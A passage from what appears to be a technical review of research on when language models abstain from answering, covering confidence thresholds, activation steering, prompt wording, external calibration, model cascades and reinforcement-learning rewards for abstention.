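|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 20 | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 18 | 79% | 29% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 22 | 69% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.6% | 18 | 35% | 5% |

GPT-4o answers about a fifth of the questions at 50% confidence and abstains on a third of those at 90%, so it doesn't have a sharp boundary at 77%. With the same prompt, Gemma usually answers at 50% confidence, while GPT-4o usually abstains.

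Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their finding that confidence guides abstention therefore comes only from models that abstained fairly often.

These percentages apply to rescaled confidence. For GPT-4o, a rescaled confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 99.98% if the other three options share the remainder equally. Someone who applied a 77% cutoff to the raw probabilities would accept many answers on which GPT-4o would usually abstain.

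The gradual slope may seem to contradict the exact boundary at a margin of zero. With greedy decoding, a model abstains whenever the abstaining option has the highest score, so that boundary has no width. But confidence in the first phase doesn't fix the score of an option that appears only in the second. GPT-4o may be 80% confident on two questions and give "5" the highest score on one of them but not on the other. The slope describes this variation between questions. (DeepSeek is a partial exception. Kumaran and colleagues sampled its answers at T = 0.7, so some of its slope may come from random draws.)

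Confidence was a much better predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions than question difficulty, question content or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. Its effect was roughly ten times as large as theirs. But confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the overall rate and 1 means perfect prediction, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions had other sources.

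One predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions is related to the confidence it states in words. Adding this to the other predictors raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. GPT-4o's stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.546 compared with 0.746 for the rescaled probabilities. Its abstentions partly follow a signal that has little to do with whether its answers are right, which helps explain why it abstained in so many cases where its answer was right.

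The first two phases can't establish that low confidence causes abstention. An unusual name in a question, for example, might lower the model's confidence and separately make abstaining more likely.

### Steering Gemma towards or away from abstention

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's internal activity directly. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it did so only slightly. They averaged the internal activity just before the reply for each group, then subtracted the slight-preference average from the strong-preference one. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to Gemma's activity on new questions to make it resemble the strong-preference group, or subtract to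 make it resemble the other.

On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The two steered rates are averages over separate interventions in layers 30 to 40, in the middle of the network, where steering had the largest effect. The added vector was at most 6% of the size of the existing activity.

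Accuracy changed much less than the abstention rate. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right at the low-confidence end and 53.7% at the high-confidence end. It answered about 60 more of every 100 questions at the high-confidence end, and about half of those extra answers were right, close to the 55.1% it scored when it had to answer everything. Steering changed how often Gemma abstained but didn't make it much better at choosing when to abstain.

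This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation, because Kumaran and colleagues changed the activity and left the questions as they were. However, they sorted the 50 questions by the difference between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the vector may contain a direct tendency to abstain as well as low confidence in the answer. That tendency would produce more abstentions however confident the model was.

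A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the best answer, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. The first figure is large partly because the measure behind it includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The analysis also assumes that steering had no unmeasured side effects that influenced both this measure and how often Gemma abstained.

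### When the prompt states the threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the model in the prompt to silently estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. The model was to give its answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold and otherwise choose "5", which now meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help. They used thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

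Higher thresholds led to more abstention, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions the model would abstain on. But none of the models applied the threshold exactly. At 80% confidence, a model that did so would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed 80%. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%, compared with about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek came closest on average, but its transition from answering to abstaining was also the most gradual, with a width of 39 points.

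GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was roughly 1.8 times its confidence minus 98, with both measured in percent. At 60% confidence, it therefore abstained about half the time even when the threshold was only 10%. Raising the threshold by ten percentage points made the answers it still gave only about one point more accurate.

The wording of the prompt affected how often Gemma abstained as much as the threshold did. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. The main experiment used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate, so it shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold but doesn't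 establish that it usually will.

Only the number changed between versions of a prompt, so the differences in abstention must come from the threshold, apart from any random variation between runs. The experiment provides less evidence about the mechanism. Kumaran and colleagues describe two stages, in which the model first forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. They mean this to describe what the model computes overall and make no claim about how the network carries it out.

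A model therefore commits "once it is past the boundary" only in the sense that it becomes gradually more likely to commit as its confidence rises. Where this rise occurs depends on the model and the prompt. This description also omits the many questions on which a model abstains despite high confidence in a right answer.

### Late layers can push too weakly or too hard

Nguyen and colleagues and Ling and colleagues both describe a shift towards abstention in late layers. Their accounts seem to conflict over whether this shift is too weak or too strong, but they focus on different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise unanswerable questions, on which the shift is often too weak to stop the model from committing to an answer. Ling and colleagues claim that late layers replace correct answers with "Unknown", but they studied logic problems with a definite answer, on which "Unknown"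 is always wrong.

Both can happen in the same model if the late push occurs on the wrong questions. Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models leaned towards abstaining on 42% of the answerable MuSiQue questions. The set-ups also differ, because Ling and colleagues listed "Unknown" among the allowed answers, which by itself makes the word more likely, while Nguyen and colleagues measured the first word of a free reply.

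A change that appears only in a model's late layers is weak evidence of a special mechanism for abstaining, because other decisions also become visible late. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a prompt tells a model not to use a particular word. The word's probability stayed near zero through the first 22 of 28 layers, and successes and failures diverged only in the last six. In difficult cases, the instruction cut the word's final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when it worked, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. The late correction was sometimes too weak in this task also, although the task did not involve uncertainty.

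The method of reading the layers may add to this impression. Ling and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to earlier layers, but those layers may represent an answer in a form that this conversion can't decode. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens, which addresses this by learning a translation for each layer that brings its activity closer to the form the final conversion uses. Both lenses only read the activity, so neither can show that a layer caused the final answer.

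Activation patching can test this by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) uses both the logit lens and activation patching on a related problem, in which misleading labels on the examples in a prompt lead a small Llama model to the wrong answer. The logit lens showed the right answer in the middle layers almost every time, with or without the misleading labels. Patching the five most influential of the model's 16 layers was enough to close 89% of the gap that the misleading labels had caused.

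A similar test of the claim about "Unknown" would copy late-layer activity from a run without that option into a run with it. If the model then gave the correct definitive answer, that would show that late-layer activity can reverse the abstention. Ling and colleagues only read the activity in the layers and did not change it. They also found that "Unknown" had almost the same score on problems where the model wrongly abstained as on problems that it got wrong even without the option, so that score alone is not enough to tell whether a model that abstained would have answered correctly without the option.

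## What does make a model abstain on the right items?

The most dependable method so far is to check a confidence score on labelled examples of the same task, then have software abstain when the score falls below a threshold. Prompts can make a model abstain far more often, but they also tend to make it withhold many right answers. Training has given mixed results, and in the worst case the model abstains on everything.

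To compare the methods, one has to know what the model would have answered when it abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let a model answer or abstain, then ask for its best guess on every question it declined. They compute

J = (share of wrong answers withheld) − (share of right answers withheld)

J is 1 if the model withholds all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and 0 if it abstains at random. In the earlier 100-claim example, choosing "unclear" for the 20 coin flips withholds 10 of the 20 wrong labels and 10 of the 80 right ones, so J is 0.50 − 0.125, or 0.375. Choosing it for 20 random claims withholds a fifth of each, so J is 0. In the 2023 fact-checking test, J was 0.04 for the March version of GPT-4 and 0.33 for the June version. J also approaches 0 when a model answers nearly everything or nearly nothing, so it is fairest to compare methods with the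 same coverage.

### Adding a line to the prompt

Moon tested how 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models responded to a stated threshold. They came from the same four recipes as Moon's test of overconfidence, but Moon added the released version of each to the two earlier training stages. The main comparison used 500 trivia questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. The prompt gave a threshold and a matching reward for abstaining. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining 0.75 and a wrong answer 0.

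With this rule alone, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. Even without a scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Making the rule stricter by raising its threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced abstention, by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt contained the line and by 5.5 points when it didn't.

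With the line, the checkpoints already abstained on 93% of the questions at the 50% threshold, so a higher threshold could add little. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

A consistency check doesn't require knowing how confident the model is. If its confidence in an answer stays the same, a model that follows the rule can't abstain at a threshold of 50% and then answer the same question at 90%. With the rule alone, the checkpoints made such inconsistent decisions on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, averaging 13.5%, though Moon can't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed the model's confidence. With the added line, the range fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models followed the rule better, because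 a model that always abstains also passes the check.

With the line, the models were more likely to abstain on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. At the 50% threshold they answered only 7% of the questions, but 82% of those answers were right, compared with about 47% (inferred from Moon's figures) when they had to answer everything. However, these averages imply that the models withheld about 88% of their right answers as well as 98% of their wrong ones, which gives a J of only about 0.1.

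Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 75%, abstention was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as penalty points, and 35% and 10% in two paraphrases. With a line that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold, it was 55%.

### Do larger models follow a threshold better?

Moon tested whether models can use a threshold separately from the harder task of judging their own answers. Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was right, then asked the model to give the answer or abstain under a stated rule. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a measure where a model that applies the rule exactly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

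Some larger models did much better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. In three model families, the larger model responded more than the smaller one. But this didn't carry over to questions where the models had to judge their own answers. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention on those questions by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Phi-4. Abstention also barely changed for two models with 32 billion parameters.

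Leading models respond to the threshold, but not accurately enough. Moon reports that the four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored lower than if they had never answered. GPT-4o's abstentions in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues were similarly far from matching the stated threshold.

### Rewards for abstaining

Zong and colleagues put three things into one prompt: a request for a confidence number, announced payoffs, and five general principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile above a confidence of 70%. They compared this prompt, which they call I-CALM, with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. They also compared it with a threshold applied by software to the model's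 stated confidence, set to give the same coverage as I-CALM. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29% | 88% | 53% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 66% | 18% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" instruction | 70% | 47% | 16% | 0.31 |
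| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Threshold on stated confidence | 71% | 48% | 15% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 50% | 12% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold on stated confidence | 45% | 64% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 69% | 20% | 0.49 |

The simple instruction made Llama 3 8B decline almost every question. I-CALM was much better at making models abstain on the right items. Zong and colleagues report that it improved J by an average of 28.7% over the threshold on stated confidence. J worsened by 8% for GPT-5 mini but improved by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

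They also removed parts of GPT-5 mini's prompt one at a time. Without the request for a confidence number, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and J from 0.44 to 0.30, so the model abstained more often but was worse at choosing which items to abstain on. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and J fell to 0.33. The principles mattered less for this model, as J fell only to 0.38 without them.

The payoffs work, but not because the model calculates with them. The next table shows what GPT-5 mini did under more extreme payoffs. The fourth column gives the confidence, calculated from the payoffs, above which answering scores higher on average than abstaining.

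| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 changed almost nothing, though it should have stopped nearly all answers. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a clear effect. Even an answer that was certain to be right then scored 39 points less than abstaining, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of its right answers. A user can therefore choose payoffs by trying several on labelled items, but can't derive them from how much harm an error would really do.

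All of these questions ask for a name or another short fact. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a task closer to labelling, in which GPT-5.4 searched for evidence on 95 claims and called each one confirmed, refuted or uncertain. It chose "uncertain" for six, five of which rested on web pages, news or forums, the weakest outside sources in Yang's ranking. It got 87 of the other 89 right. A version that searched the web and always had to decide got 93 of the 95 right, so it must have been right on at least four of the six claims that the first version left open. Allowing "uncertain" therefore gave up several right verdicts without reducing the number of wrong ones, but with so few errors to prevent, the test set is too easy to tell us much about abstention.

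### Setting the threshold outside the model

Applying the threshold in software avoids the problem that models don't apply a threshold stated in the prompt. The model always gives its best label, and the software decides whether to use it. Raising the threshold then can't increase coverage.

The procedure starts with a confidence score for each label, which can be the label's probability or a number that the model writes. Moon instead asked the model in a new chat whether its answer was correct and used the probability of the option that confirmed it. Such scores are usually too high, so the next step is to recalibrate them on items with known labels, which Moon did by isotonic regression. Without this step, at a threshold of 75%, the checkpoints earned 0.65 points per question, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by always abstaining.

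The user then sets a threshold and passes every item below it to a person or a stronger model. If the user knows how much worse an error is than an abstention, Chow's rule gives the threshold.

Moon compared this procedure with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: coverage | "I abstain" line: accuracy | External threshold: coverage | External threshold: accuracy |
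|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 50%, the external threshold earned 0.067 more points per question and did better for all 12 checkpoints. It withheld about 75% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones, which gives a J of about 0.44. At 75%, the two methods did not clearly differ. At 90%, both earned about as much as never answering, because the models were rarely sure enough of an answer.

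The gain at 50% probably comes from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When Moon used the confidence score to select only as many questions as the models had answered with the "I abstain" line, the selected answers were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The models already ranked their answers fairly well when they abstained, but the prompt could not make them stop abstaining at the right point.

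These results also used labels from the questions under test, though never a question's own label. Moon fitted the curve mentioned earlier, which failed on more obscure subjects, on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA. With a threshold of 75%, it let through 29% of the answers and earned 0.071 points less per question than the "I abstain" line. Presumably, answers with the same score were wrong more often on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. A curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but at 50% the external threshold still earned 0.104 points more than the line. Reusing labels from an easier task is therefore riskier than reusing labels from a harder one.

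The number of labelled questions also matters. For the released OLMo 3 model at 75%, a curve fitted on 100 labelled questions did slightly worse than always abstaining, while one fitted on 200 did slightly better. Using all 2,540 available questions added little more.

### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

Users often know which error rate they can accept, but not the relative cost of an error and an abstention. They could look for the lowest threshold that meets the target on their labelled items, but a threshold chosen this way may have met it by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that allows for luck. The user lists K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each one, software counts the accepted items n and the errors among them F, and computes an upper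 bound on the true error rate:

B = F / n + √( ln(K / δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The software picks the threshold that accepts the most items while B stays at or below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

Suppose there are ten candidates, δ is 5%, and one threshold accepts 300 labelled items with 12 errors. The observed error rate is 4%, but the bound is 0.04 + 0.094, or about 13%. Dong and Shinnou also offer an exact bound based on the binomial distribution, which gives about 8% for the same numbers. This threshold would qualify for a target of 10% with the exact bound but not with the simpler one. To guarantee an error rate of 5% with the exact bound, a threshold has to accept at least 104 labelled items with no errors, or more if there are any errors.

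δ has to be divided among the candidates, because each extra candidate raises the chance that one looks good by luck. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode omits this division and takes its candidates from the labelled items themselves, so a user who copies it doesn't get the guarantee they prove. The proof also assumes that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the guarantee wouldn't apply in a case like Moon's transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA.

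Using one threshold for several tasks can cause problems even without new data. *ufakzeka-karar* (Teke, 2026) describes a small Turkish model that returns a probability for each option and a separate "not sure" value. On 4,275 questions from seven areas, 29% of the answers met a confidence threshold of 0.9, and 6.2% of these were wrong. Only 213 answers met a stricter threshold of 0.99, but 8.5% of them were wrong. Most of the 213, including all 18 wrong answers, came from one area, recognising attempts to manipulate a chatbot. On customer support, only six of 1,340 answers reached 0.9.

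### Decision models as a first stage

Decision models such as Kev-9B make external thresholds easier to apply because they output probabilities. TypeSafe released the first commercial decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and developers published open models with the same interface within days. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev and 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, such as recognising emotions, political ideology or misinformation. They used three tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

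Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks. The median gap was 11.6 points in macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all the labels). Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best language model for each task after seeing the results, which makes the gap somewhat larger than the one a user would face. Jev's advantage is its price, which was a median of 44 times lower than that of the best language model for the task. Jev labelled all 7,977 items for 21 cents, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost 63 dollars.

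Jev's confidence was useful on most tasks but not all. On the median task, it gave 38% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, and 81.5% of those labels were right. Across tasks, the accuracy of these high-confidence labels ranged from 97.5% for figurative language to 38.3% for empathy in peer-support conversations. On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, and its accuracy on all items was 37.1%, so withholding the less confident labels would barely have improved accuracy. No language model did well on this task, though a classifier trained on the task's own labels did in 2023.

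Accuracy was low on the empathy task but confidence was not, so a user can't recognise such a failure from the confidence scores. Detecting one requires a sample of labelled items from each task. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's calibration to be worse on features of Indian English, but its calibration error there was 0.063, the lowest of all the models on that task.

The confidence a language model writes in its answer can be better calibrated than probabilities from a system built to produce them. Jev, which is such a system, had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.157. That was lower than 16 of the 19 language models that wrote out their confidence, but the other three, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, had errors between 0.066 and 0.075.

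Rafe and Das also found that Jev's usefulness depends on the task. The largest share of labels that Jev could keep with at most 5% errors was 93% for sorting requests to a virtual assistant, 13% for a set of business decisions, and zero for four social-science tasks taken together. These figures are best cases, because they come from thresholds chosen on the same items. Antunes and colleagues cite another result from the same comparison, in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between the options' descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers.

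A team with many labelled examples may not need a decision model. A small classifier that Rafe and Das trained on the task's own labels classified 95.3% of the requests to a virtual assistant correctly, compared with 91.3% for Jev. The small classifier was also the most accurate model on most of their other tasks.

### When passing items on helps

In a cascade, a cheap model labels everything and software sends its least confident labels to a stronger model. Rafe and Das show that the accuracy of a cascade is

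A = A₁ + e × D

where A₁ is the cheap model's accuracy, e is the share of items sent on, and D is the stronger model's accuracy on those items minus the cheap model's. Suppose the cheap model gets 70 of 100 claims right and sends 40 of them on. On these 40, it was right 18 times and the stronger model is right 26 times, so the cascade gets 78 right. If the stronger model would have been right on 50 of the other 60 claims, it would get 76 alone. The cascade beats it because the cheap model got 52 of those 60 right. A cascade can beat the stronger model only if the cheap model is more accurate on the items it keeps.

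In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, a cascade with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second model had a median accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku alone, at 27% of Haiku's cost. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, the cascade almost matched Gemini alone (67.4% against 67.8%) at 56% of its cost. They attribute the gain to the models making errors on different items. They tried six thresholds on the same items they used to report accuracy, so a user who has to fix the threshold in advance should expect slightly worse results. Rafe and Das choose theirs on separate data for this reason.

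A decision model with an abstain option still needs a threshold. Antunes and colleagues gave their small model 627 questions with a "none of these" option, which was the right choice for 146 of them. When they required a probability of at least 50% for that option, the model correctly abstained on 25% of the 146 and wrongly abstained on 2.5% of the other questions. A separate score for how well the best option fits the text flagged 66% of the 146, but also wrongly flagged 29% of the questions that had a right option.

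The fit score had a higher J than the "none of these" probability, 0.37 against 0.23. But the two scores separated the two groups of questions about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for the fit score and 0.79 for the "none of these" probability. Much of the difference in J therefore comes from where the 50% cutoff falls on each scale. A lower cutoff for "none of these" would catch more of the 146 questions but cause more false alarms. These results come from the model's own developers and from artificial data, so they are weak evidence of how often other models would miss such items.

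### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to choose better when to abstain. A common reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of a right answer is below 50%, as in the earlier grading example. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed, from 1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. If the reward falls linearly between these values, it equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This doubles the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining but keeps the threshold at 50%.

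Terven and colleagues compared two uses of training with Qwen3-14B. In one, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to choose between answering and abstaining at a threshold given in the prompt. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether the original model's answers were right. The baseline was a filter based on the original model's judgment of its own answers, recalibrated on 500 questions.

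| Method | Coverage on TriviaQA | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Recalibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Terven and colleagues averaged these figures over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used in the reinforcement learning. The selector did better even when coverage was nearly equal. At the 65% threshold, the filter and the selector both answered about 40% of the questions, but errors were 23.0% with the filter and 16.2% with the selector. The selector also took less time to train. Its three runs took about two hours in total, while the twelve runs of reinforcement learning took almost 24.

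On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, the selector again scored better than the filter on average, but slightly worse than never answering. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it only on TriviaQA, so it had the same problem as Moon's curve.

The reinforcement learning variations they compared had no reliable effect, but such training may still be useful. In an earlier phase of the project, Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA after training with penalties for errors than after training with right-or-wrong rewards. Moon also cites work in which models trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.

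Moon trained the released OLMo 3 model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly removed this inconsistency. In both versions, abstention still depended partly on the exact wording of the prompt. At 75%, the two-threshold version answered 1% of questions, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." raised this to over 90%. The four-threshold version also went back to answering when given this instruction. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which, at a threshold not used in training, did better than it would have by always abstaining.

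### How training can end in constant abstention

In the method Terven and colleagues used, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average of the others. The reward is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the threshold. If all the replies are answers, raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers every reward by 0.3 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from questions where its replies include both answers and abstentions.

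The opposite case, where all the replies abstain, is worse because every reward is 0, no reply is better than average, and so the rewards don't change the model. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) on models that collapse into always abstaining during such training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) adds that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, can stop working at the same time.

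A model that gets most of its training questions wrong is especially at risk of learning to abstain in general before it learns which questions it can answer, because abstaining earns more than answering on most of them. An occasional answer would restore the reward signal, but on hard questions that answer will usually be wrong, and the penalty then makes abstaining even more likely.
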